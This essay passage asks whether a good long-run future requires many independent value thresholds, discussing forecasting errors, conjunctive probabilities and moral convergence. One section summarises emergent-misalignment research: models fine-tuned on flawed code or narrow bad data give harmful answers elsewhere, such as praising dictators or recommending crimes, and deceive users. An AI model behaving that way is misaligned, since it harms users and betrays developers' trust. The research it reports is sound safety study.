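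No country met all the social thresholds and stayed within all the environmental limits. This alone is weak evidence of a conflict, because three countries passed one set and sixteen passed the other, so the expected overlap would be less than half a country even if the two sets were unrelated. The results for the other countries are better evidence. The United States met nine social thresholds and exceeded all seven limits, while Sri Lanka exceeded none and met only three thresholds. Wherever O'Neill and colleagues found a statistically significant link between a social indicator and resource use, better social results went with higher use. Vietnam was a partial exception, with six thresholds met and only one limit exceeded.

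A forecaster who looked only at the social indicators would conclude that good things occur together, but would see a serious conflict after adding the environmental indicators. The choice of dimensions affects how correlated they appear, as well as their number, n.

This matters for the long-run future because the social indicators all concern a country's own human residents. Several of them, such as nutrition, sanitation and electricity, come close to measuring the same thing, poverty. None covers farm animals, and no country has yet had to decide how to treat digital minds. The environmental results may be a better guide to those cases, since they too involve harms that fall largely on others. Countries also trade with, copy and sometimes conquer one another, so the 109 countries are far from independent data points. Most of the thresholds are also modest, so they offer little evidence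 about whether near-best achievements would go together.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The way developers train AI systems is another possible common cause, and researchers can test it with experiments. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

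The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. That suggests the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code, and not just to the code.

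Other kinds of bad training data have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each with narrow training in one field, which was medicine, finance or sports. On 168 questions from outside those fields, 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers were misaligned. On nine out of ten test questions, the finance and sports models also became more inclined towards harmful answers that the medical model had written. Training in different fields seems to have changed the models in much the same way.

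Nadaf looked for that direction inside a medium-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases showed how it represented the two kinds of speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields, including code, and found that the differences overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would.

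Nadaf then blocked this shared pattern while training the model on bad data. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to a model not trained on bad data raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This comes close to directly showing a common cause, because changing one pattern in the model made its answers on many subjects better or worse.

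There are two reasons for caution. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how to teach a model a narrow lesson without the broad effect. And when Nadaf trained the model on flawed code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% when the code was framed as educational. Betley and colleagues had found less misalignment when the code was framed as educational.

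Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of how much of the damage is shared. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, they trained eight open models on each of thirteen narrow datasets and measured changes in eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result.

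Averaged over the datasets, no behaviour improved noticeably in any model. Ministral-3-14B, the most susceptible model, got worse on all eight behaviours, by between 0.18 and 0.73, though some of this may reflect a general loss of ability. If the behaviours were unrelated, bad training in one area should leave most of the others unchanged.

But a single score for broad misalignment, based on the original eight questions, explained only about 60% of the variation in the eight behaviours. Among pairs of trained models with the same score, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.08, but its deception score rose by 0.43. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as broad but uneven. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow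 training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

Some models may also be less susceptible to the effect. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested changed least, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed at all. The researchers suspect that their training method had less influence on this model because of its unusual design, so the small change may not mean the model is any safer.

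If AI systems come to make or shape most important decisions, these results are a reason to expect dimensions of value to succeed or fail together to some extent. Developers might protect many dimensions at once by giving a system good dispositions, or damage many through a careless choice. However, the eight behaviours are kinds of misconduct that developers already train models to avoid. A model could avoid all of them and still be wrong about how many people there should be, or what to do with distant galaxies.

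### Whether AI can learn values as a whole

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has raised a related doubt about the fragility of value. In the usual thought experiments, someone writes down everything people care about and forgets an item, such as novelty or consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face by hand and forgetting the nostrils. A system that has learned from many pictures of faces may produce faces that look slightly wrong, but it is unlikely to leave out a part.

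An AI that learned human values from examples might likewise get all of them roughly right. Its errors would be small and spread across many dimensions, instead of removing one dimension entirely. Such an AI might meet every threshold if the thresholds were modest, but under the product rule, many small shortfalls could still compound into a large loss.

Evidence from present-day models partly supports this. Before any bad training, the model Nadaf studied gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at the eight standard questions. The shared pattern Nadaf found also suggests that models learn good and bad conduct as connected wholes, not as a list of separate rules. If so, they are less likely to miss an item, but one change could affect everything.

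A model can answer most questions acceptably and still lack much of something as basic as honesty. In tests by Domingues and colleagues that put models in situations where they might mislead someone, the original models already gave deceptive answers 46–70% of the time.

Grace's comparison is also about ordinary faces. A system that recognises them well may still give its highest score to a strange image that no person would call a face. This worry is behind the extremal Goodhart argument that Carlsmith discusses. Tests of how models answer questions don't settle whether a powerful AI would go wrong this way, but they make it hard to argue that an AI would leave out a human value just because nobody had written it down.

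### Succeeding every time

Emergent misalignment concerns what happens when training goes wrong. Whether a very capable system's remaining failures also come together is a separate question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly on all four tries, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

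The five best models got 96–98% of single tries right. If all sixteen tries were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.8% success rate would pass 59% of families (0.968¹⁶), but the models passed many more than that.

| Model | Single try | Family pass rate if all 16 tries were independent | Family pass rate if only the four questions were independent | Actual family pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
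| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 60% | 83% | 85.8% |

The fourth column shows the rate at which a model answered one question correctly on all four tries, raised to the fourth power. That rate averaged 95.5%. The column's values are within about three percentage points of the actual results, so nearly all the dependence is between repeated tries at the same question. A model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again, but its failures on one variant are little help in predicting how it will do on the next.

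When a leading model had trouble with a family of questions, it was usually with only one of them. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had few problems with the other three. Something about that variant was hard, even though Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four followed the same logic.

This is some evidence for premise 2. The four questions in a family test the same skill, and the same model answers them after the same training, so they share about as many causes as separate tests can. Those causes seem to have made success likely on all four without making the few remaining failures tend to occur together. The good regime in the two-regime model works the same way, and a wise and well-run society might too.

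Models fail at easy tasks less often than the exam suggests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. This selection may also have affected how failures are spread within a family. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting overlapping objects. Such errors may have little in common with the reasons a society would neglect freedom or mistreat digital minds. An exam question also gives no one the chance to notice and correct a mistake.

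### Long tasks with many steps

AI agents can check their results as they work through long tasks. Ord's half-life model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute. The model is in effect a conjunctive argument, since any step could end the attempt.

The model predicts that an agent's success rate will rise from 50% to 80% when tasks are 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5). An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should thus manage 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which supplied the data that Ord analysed, reports a larger gap, with tasks having to be four to six times shorter, or about 10 to 15 minutes in this example.

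One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Agents then fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, and reach an 80% success rate only on very short tasks. Repeated attempts can reveal such differences. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If it has an independent 50% chance on each attempt, two attempts at the same task both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts succeed half the time.

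The real data are closer to the second case. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis in which all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Repeated tries in the exam cluster in a similar way. Because tasks vary so much in difficulty, success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's risk of failure rises, falls or stays the same as it works.

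*Within-task hazards of AI agents* describes four experiments in which two open models did the same task at two lengths. When the task had twice as many steps, the models did worse even on the first steps, which both versions shared. Much of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists of information the models had to read. A forecaster who measured success on short tasks and applied the product formula to long ones would have been too optimistic.

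Something similar could happen to a society facing many problems at once, because attention is limited. Adding dimensions would then lower the odds of success on each one, and the joint probability would fall faster than pⁿ. But the analogy between steps and dimensions is loose. An agent's steps come in a fixed order and serve a single goal, and the attempt ends when the task does. A society can work on freedom and peace at the same time, may find that they conflict, and can return to a problem generations after getting it wrong.

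## The assumption that the number of dimensions is fixed

Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, O'Neill and colleagues chose eleven social indicators, and Fanning and Raworth used 21 for much the same purpose. If each item had an independent 0.9 probability of passing, the chance of passing all of them would be 35% with ten items and 11% with 21. Premise 3 treats n as a fact about the future, but much of the difference in length between such lists comes from how finely their makers chose to divide things.

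### The splitting problem

Suppose a forecaster treats freedom as one dimension with an 80% chance of passing, and a society passes only if it has enough freedom of speech and enough freedom of religion. A colleague might instead list the two freedoms as separate dimensions, but this doesn't change the possible futures, so the chance of passing on both must still be 80%. If the two are independent and equally likely to pass, each must have a √0.8, or about 89.4%, chance of passing.

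If a dimension with an 80% chance of success is split into ten independent parts, each part needs a 97.8% chance to keep the total at 80%. Giving each part the original 80% instead would lower the total to 64% with two parts and 11% with ten, even though only the list has changed.

The halves might not be independent. If exactly the same societies protect each freedom, each half can have the same 0.8 pass probability as the whole. If no society fails on both, each half can have a pass probability of 0.9. A forecaster who assigns 0.8 to each half is therefore right only if the halves always pass or fail together, in which case multiplying the probabilities is a mistake.

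This error is easy to make with real lists. Nussbaum counts senses, imagination and thought as a single capability. Counting them as three would lengthen her list from ten items to twelve and, at 0.9 each, cut the joint probability from 35% to 28%, even though the requirements of justice would be the same. Merging dimensions can wrongly raise the joint probability. If ten dimensions at 0.9 are merged into five pairs, each pair should be at 0.81, but someone who leaves each pair at 0.9 will get 59% instead of 35%.

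Splitting a dimension sometimes changes the standard. A society might meet the threshold for freedom as a whole because excellent freedom of speech makes up for mild restrictions on religion. Separate thresholds for speech and religion would rule out that compensation, so the joint probability should fall. The forecaster has then adopted a stricter view of what makes a future acceptable, and needs a moral argument for it.

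The product model has the same problem. A society that scores 0.8 for freedom would naturally score about 0.8 for each of the two freedoms, and their product is 0.64. The average rule is less sensitive, since the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is still 0.8. But freedom now counts twice when averaged with everything else.

So n is meaningful only together with the odds assigned at that level of detail. If the dimensions are independent, splitting one into parts doesn't change the sum of −ln p over the whole list. Freedom contributes 0.223 to that sum as one dimension, and two halves at 89.4% contribute 0.112 each. The total grows only when the list gains a requirement that some otherwise acceptable futures would fail.

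Premises 3 and 4 therefore have to be defended together. Anyone can make n large by dividing the items more finely, but the probability of each item then moves towards 1. The argument needs a long list of items that are still clearly uncertain after the division.

### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

When people lengthen a list of conditions, they often don't raise the probability they give each one. In 2016 Yudkowsky used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a pattern in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination.

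Silver had listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later reference article on the idea, he gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. At 50% each, the chance of passing all six is about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 74%.

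Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2% was too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it shows that a candidate who had passed four stages looked much stronger than the forecast implied.

Silver came to think the number was wrong too. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Six stages give 10–15% if the chance of passing each is 68–73%. An error of about 20 percentage points per stage, which might seem tolerable in a political forecast, made the final answer six to ten times too low.

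Yudkowsky makes three main charges against this style of reasoning:

- People multiply the odds that each stage seems to have at the outset, when they should use the odds given that every earlier stage succeeded. Even people who know the rule adjust too little, because it's hard to imagine how much a run of surprises would change their minds.
- People avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. With enough stages at middling odds, any outcome looks improbable, and a motivated sceptic can always add another stage.
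- People overlook alternative routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

### Which charges apply to value thresholds

The charge about earlier successes is fairly strong here. Suppose a forecaster starts with peace and finishes with digital minds. The last factor should be the probability that a society gets digital minds right, given that it has already got everything else right. A society with such a remarkable record would probably have succeeded for a reason. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post makes the same point about cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. If the early steps went surprisingly well, that might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of most of the later steps.

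In the earlier model, where all dimensions share one unknown pass probability, a forecaster who made this mistake would put the chance of passing all ten dimensions at 0.1% instead of 9.1%. This criticism is weaker against Williams, because his readers would learn little about the other practices from finding out that one is acceptable.

Avoiding extreme probabilities becomes a bigger problem as the list of dimensions gets longer. Someone who never goes above 95% can't give fifty independent dimensions a joint probability of more than 7.7%, whatever the evidence. An even chance would require 98.6% on each. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially at risk. He notes that the market price for Trump implied roughly a 90% chance at one of the two remaining stages and 80% at the other. Those figures would have sounded rash without the market.

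A forecaster can estimate the same thing at several levels of detail. Someone who gives freedom 0.8 as a whole, but gets 0.64 by multiplying the probabilities of its two halves, has to revise at least one of those numbers. Raising every figure to 99% wouldn't fix the problem, because those figures would also need evidence. Nobody knows how a society thousands of years from now will treat kinds of mind that don't exist yet, and moderate odds may be an honest report of that ignorance.

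The objection about alternative routes doesn't apply if every threshold is required. Trump could skip the last stage because he had already won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. An acceptable future can't skip a threshold, because premise 1 makes clearing every threshold part of what "acceptable" means. Anyone who thinks a future could be acceptable without clearing one of them is disputing premise 1.

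Alternative routes still matter within a single dimension. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a society never creates digital minds. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the law protects them well enough, and without such laws, a 30% chance that they have decent lives anyway. The pass probability is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 75%. A forecaster who considered only legal protection would have said 50%.

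### In defence of breaking a forecast into steps

The chain rule is valid, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy in itself. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" makes this easy to forget, and people may dismiss an argument because it has stages, without finding a mistake in any of them.

Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), Kaufman replied that all his odds were already conditional on the earlier steps going well. For example, he estimated the chance of the cryonics company going out of business assuming that society hadn't collapsed. He also gave low odds to revival being too expensive, because a world where the earlier steps had gone well would probably have very cheap computers.

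Kaufman assumed that revival would mean scanning the brain and running it on a computer, but he also considered physically reviving a frozen body, and put the chance of that below 0.1%. He had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the answer had been high enough, so he had little reason to want a low estimate. But he conceded that it is hard to imagine a long run of successes, and that his first version had included too many "other" categories, which together had a 75% chance of causing failure.

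Kaufman's broader defence is that the method is common and useful. Businesses estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who continue at each step. He thinks these estimates do much better than a single guess at the overall rate. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down all the time, though this is only one person's recollection. Website owners can check each step against thousands of past visitors, but nobody can count how many civilisations treated digital minds well after securing religious freedom.

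Joe Carlsmith has faced the same criticism over a report that estimates the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by multiplying the odds on a series of premises. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepts that the worry is a real one but replies that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. Good Judgment later asked some of its best forecasters to put their own odds on the premises, as Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

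### The same error in reverse

Readers who avoid extreme odds can also overestimate the chance of an outcome when an argument lists many ways for it to happen. Suppose there are 100 independent ways for a society to commit a moral catastrophe, and each really has a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one is about 10%. A cautious reader who won't go below 1% for any of them will put the chance of at least one at about 63%.

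Williams's argument from a list of possible errors therefore has the same weakness as an argument from a conjunctive list of requirements. Both become more pessimistic as the list grows, unless the odds on each item change to match.

How someone breaks down a single dimension can push the answer either way. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith's report asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe rather than what would have to happen to make humanity safe. Lifland thinks this choice may bias readers towards low estimates of the risk.

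The treatment of digital minds can also be broken down in both ways. For things to go well, society might have to work out which systems are conscious, agree that they matter, pass laws to protect them, enforce those laws and keep them in force. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance of success is 17%. For things to go badly, society might have to create conscious systems, put them to work in conditions that harm them, fail to notice, resist reform once people do notice, and go on resisting it for centuries. If each of these steps also has a 70% chance, the chance of failure is 17%, so the chance of success is 83%. A forecaster could find all ten estimates reasonable and still not know whether to believe 17% or 83%.

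### How people judge compound events

Psychological experiments on how well people combine probabilities seem at first to count against Yudkowsky. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. They judged the series as if its probability were closer to the probabilities of its individual events than it really was. As a result, they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

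Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment of this kind. One bet paid out if a person drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. A second paid out if they drew a red marble in a single draw from a bag that was 50% red. Most people preferred the first bet, although it had a 48% chance of success and the second had a 50% chance. Most also preferred the second bet to a third, which had a 52% chance and paid out if they drew at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red.

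Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from a number in front of them, such as the 90%, and don't move far enough from it. They found something similar when they gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median estimate was 512, while another group that saw the numbers in descending order had a median of 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. They thought the same habit would make people too optimistic about plans that need many things to go right, and make them underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems that break if any one part fails.

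Later research has mostly confirmed the overestimation but left its cause less clear. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one could cause another, and concluded that people don't all use the same strategy.

In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students learn the contents of five boxes by watching samples of marbles. The students' estimates for single draws were 3 or 4 percentage points too high on average, but their estimates of the chance of two particular results from two boxes were 17 or 18 points too high. About half the time, they rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible.

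More practice made the students better at ranking the combinations by likelihood, but it didn't reduce the overestimation. In a second experiment, memory aids that showed the probabilities for single draws did reduce it. For most participants, a weighted average favouring the lower probability predicted the answers better than multiplication did. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 and a weight of 80% on the lower one, this average is 0.56, while the correct product is 0.40.

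These findings are compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy because they concern a different step. In the marble experiments, the odds were known and the draws were independent, but people combined the odds incorrectly. Silver combined his odds correctly, but they were too low. Someone who judges the whole future at a glance is likely to be too hopeful if each dimension looks promising. Multiplying the estimates for each dimension removes that error, but it makes the result depend on dozens of estimates, which may all be slightly too low.

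*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) examined how the list affects those judgements. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, and estimated how many out of every 100 failures came from each branch. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Others saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches missing.

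The students with a pruned tree should have moved the missing causes into "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how far short they fell.

| Group and branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been on the pruned tree | What people estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
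| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students made only 16%. However, only 16 mechanics saw the pruned tree. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

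The 1978 study includes an experiment that parallels the splitting problem. When the researchers divided one branch into two, people judged its causes to be more important in total. In another experiment, people who saw trees with branches removed gave lower estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start.

These results don't show which tree was right, because the researchers compared people's answers with each other's rather than with records of real breakdowns. A longer list could correct an oversight or exaggerate a minor risk, so both short and long lists are suspect in the conjunctive argument. A forecaster in 1900 could hardly have listed factory farming, and would probably have allowed too little for unforeseen problems of that size. But someone who divides familiar problems into dozens of items will probably make failure look more likely than it seemed to them before.

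### The case for a long list

A better argument for a large n would identify many separate, hard questions that a society has to get right. Moorhouse and MacAskill come closest with their discussion of "free parameters" in ethics, which are questions that a moral view has to answer but has no obvious way to answer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses them to argue that if there are no objective moral facts, people who start with different intuitions probably won't end up with the same values, even after long and careful reflection.

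The essay gives these examples:

- what makes a life go well, stated precisely;
- which things, if any, are good apart from anyone's welfare;
- how to trade different goods off against one another;
- whether more of a good adds less and less value, and if so, by exactly what formula.

The method of reflection also has free parameters. People have to decide how to resolve contradictions in what they want, how much weight to give intuitions relative to simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far they are willing to drift from their original values.

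Two people could accept the same moral theory and still disagree about which future is best. Two classical utilitarians would agree that it is the one with the most happiness, but they could disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Some of those experiences may be ones that no human has had or could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that expecting two people to agree on all this is like expecting them to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

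This makes it plausible that a near-best future depends on many hard questions, but gives much less support to the claim that an acceptable future does. A society in which most minds suffer is bad under almost any theory of welfare, so a society could meet a decent minimum without deciding which theory is correct.

It's also hard to turn free parameters into a value of n. "The theory of welfare" could be one parameter or a hundred, so the splitting problem applies here too. And some mistakes lose very little value. Suppose the value of a future is x^0.6 × y^0.4, where x and y are the shares of resources that go to two goods. The best split is 60–40, but a society that wrongly thinks the goods matter equally will split its resources 50–50 and still get 98% of the best possible value. Twenty independent mistakes of that size would leave 67%, which is still a mostly-great future.

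Other mistakes could be ruinous. If one kind of experience is a hundred times as valuable as the alternatives, a civilisation that fills its galaxies with the wrong kind loses 99% of the value it could have had. One such error is worse than all twenty of the others combined. So the case for pessimism depends less on how many free parameters there are than on how quickly value falls when a society gets one slightly wrong.

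New questions could also keep appearing. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention population ethics, which asks how good it is to create more people, and stranger problems such as what to do if our world might be a simulation. A forecaster could keep n fixed by listing every question that might ever arise and counting the ones that never do as passes, but in practice nobody can write that list. Any serious estimate therefore has to allow for uncertainty about n.

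### When the number of dimensions is unknown

Suppose a reader is sure that each dimension has an independent pass probability of 0.5, but thinks it equally likely that there are two dimensions or twenty. The joint probability is 25% with two dimensions and about one in a million with twenty. The reader's overall probability is the average, 12.5%, and all but about four parts in a million of it comes from the case with two dimensions.

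Averaging the numbers of dimensions first gives a much lower answer. The average of two and twenty is eleven, and 0.5¹¹ is about 0.05%. The correct figure is about 256 times as high. Because pⁿ falls steeply at first and then flattens out, its average over the possible values of n is always at least as high as p raised to the average n.

| Pass probability p | n = 2 | n = 20 | Equally likely to be 2 or 20 | n = 11 |
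|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 in 1 million | 12.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 12% | 47% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 82% | 89.9% | 89.5% |

The relative gap between the two answers is widest when the odds on each dimension are low, which is also when a long list looks most alarming. With p = 0.5, someone who gives the short list even a 10% chance should put the joint probability at 2.5% or more, however long the other possible lists are. Tiny estimates therefore require great confidence that n is large. One critic of MacAskill suggested that hundreds of factors might reduce the expected value of the future to 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. But a 1% chance that there are only five independent factors, averaging 0.5 each, would alone contribute about 0.03% of the value of a near-best future.

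The calculation is right only if the reader is unsure how many real requirements there are. If the lists of two and twenty describe the same requirements in different detail, their items can't all have a probability of 50%. Two independent items at 50% have a joint probability of 25%, and twenty independent items would need about 93.3% each to match that. Both lists would then give 25%, so being unsure which one to use wouldn't change the joint probability.

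Uncertainty about the real requirements is mostly uncertainty about ethics, such as whether a future without adventure could be acceptable. On the reader's assumptions, a quarter of possible futures are acceptable if only two things are essential, and practically none are if twenty are. So the 12.5% isn't the share of possible futures that would turn out well.

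## The assumption that the odds on each dimension are fixed

A society that never thinks about how to treat its digital minds will treat them well only by luck. Its odds would be much better if people studied the question, cared about the answer and corrected their mistakes, even though the threshold would be the same. Premise 4 leaves out this difference because it gives each dimension a fixed pass probability, whatever people do.

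In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use wings as well as aircraft to show that a narrow target isn't always unlikely to be hit. Very few of the possible genomes of a given length code for working wings, yet animals evolved flight more than once. Engineers were trying to fly, whereas natural selection only favoured animals that left more offspring. So a process can hit a narrow target on purpose or as a side effect.

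### If most people come to want what is best

The most hopeful possibility is that nearly everyone with power works out what makes a future good and wants to bring it about. They would need to want whatever is best, even if it turned out to be something they now find odd. Someone who fights poverty because they think it's the best thing to do, but would carry on if they learned that something else was better, doesn't have this motive.

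Such agreement would raise the odds on every dimension at once. It could even give a global dictatorship a good chance of going well, since the dictator would also discover what is valuable and want to promote it. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts expected such agreement. They think it is unlikely, whether or not there are objective moral truths.

If there are objective moral truths, people who reflect for long enough may come to agree on them, but they may find those truths alien and demanding. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may prefer not to learn whether it is true. If it doesn't, they may accept the claim and do nothing, like people who think they ought to give more to charity but don't. If there are no objective moral truths, the free parameters described earlier leave little reason to expect agreement.

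People today may agree as much as they do partly because they have barely begun to reflect. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Forethought also models reflection as a random walk, in which the average distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so after a hundred times as long they are ten times as far apart.

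The spread of democracy and equal rights to many countries may be weak evidence that moral progress will continue. It could be a historical accident that a different outcome to the Second World War would have prevented. Liberal values may have spread because industrial economies reward them, in which case the trend could stop once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have conformed to make trade easier and war less likely. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in a 2024 paper, which Forethought cites but has not vetted, that Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the past 40 years on issues such as divorce and homosexuality.

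These are good reasons to doubt that people will agree on a near-best future, but they count for less against decent minimums, because a society can clear a threshold without sharing any deep moral view. Britain pressed many other countries to give up the slave trade. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill use such cases to show that moral agreement can be shallow, but shallow agreement is enough to clear a threshold, at least while the pressure lasts.

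### If a minority trades with the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in the possibility that only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, reach the right view and trade for what they want. A millionaire who loves Roman coins might buy most of the surviving coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, despite owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. A minority could similarly trade for better treatment of digital minds. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill calls this the most likely way to get close to eutopia. Superintelligent AI could help by making contracts unbreakable and bargaining much easier.

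Trade works less well when people's preferences are linear in resources. Someone with such preferences values the thousandth galaxy as much as the first, so they have none to spare. These preferences may become more common as people get richer and satisfy their other wants. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, that is about 1%. If the correct view is linear, its supporters control 1% of resources, and trade gains them little, the future may be worth only about 1% as much as the best one.

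Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a reason for more optimism, even if everyone's preferences are linear. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so each would choose the simulations if acting alone. But if they all agree to create happy civilisations, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and is 1,000 times better off by their own standards. By contrast, when only two people with linear preferences compromise on a hybrid good, neither can do much better than double what they would have had.

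The agreement is worthwhile only if more than 1,000 people take part, so it depends on power being widely spread. It is also fragile, because each person would do best by breaking it while everybody else kept to it. Governments can deal with such free-riders through taxes, but voluntary contracts may not work. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good or had reason to pay for it. If people devote a fixed share of their resources to each kind of good regardless of its price, as some models of present-day behaviour assume, a better deal won't make them spend more on the shared one.

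Threats could undo the gains from trade. Suppose groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats against one another. If resources can do as much harm as good, Forethought calculates that the future loses at most two percentage points of its value, one because those resources do no good and one because they do harm. But if bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the future contains 99 units of good and 100 units of bad, which is worse than nothing. Even threats that nobody carries out could make the future worse, because people with the right values may give in and lose most of their resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

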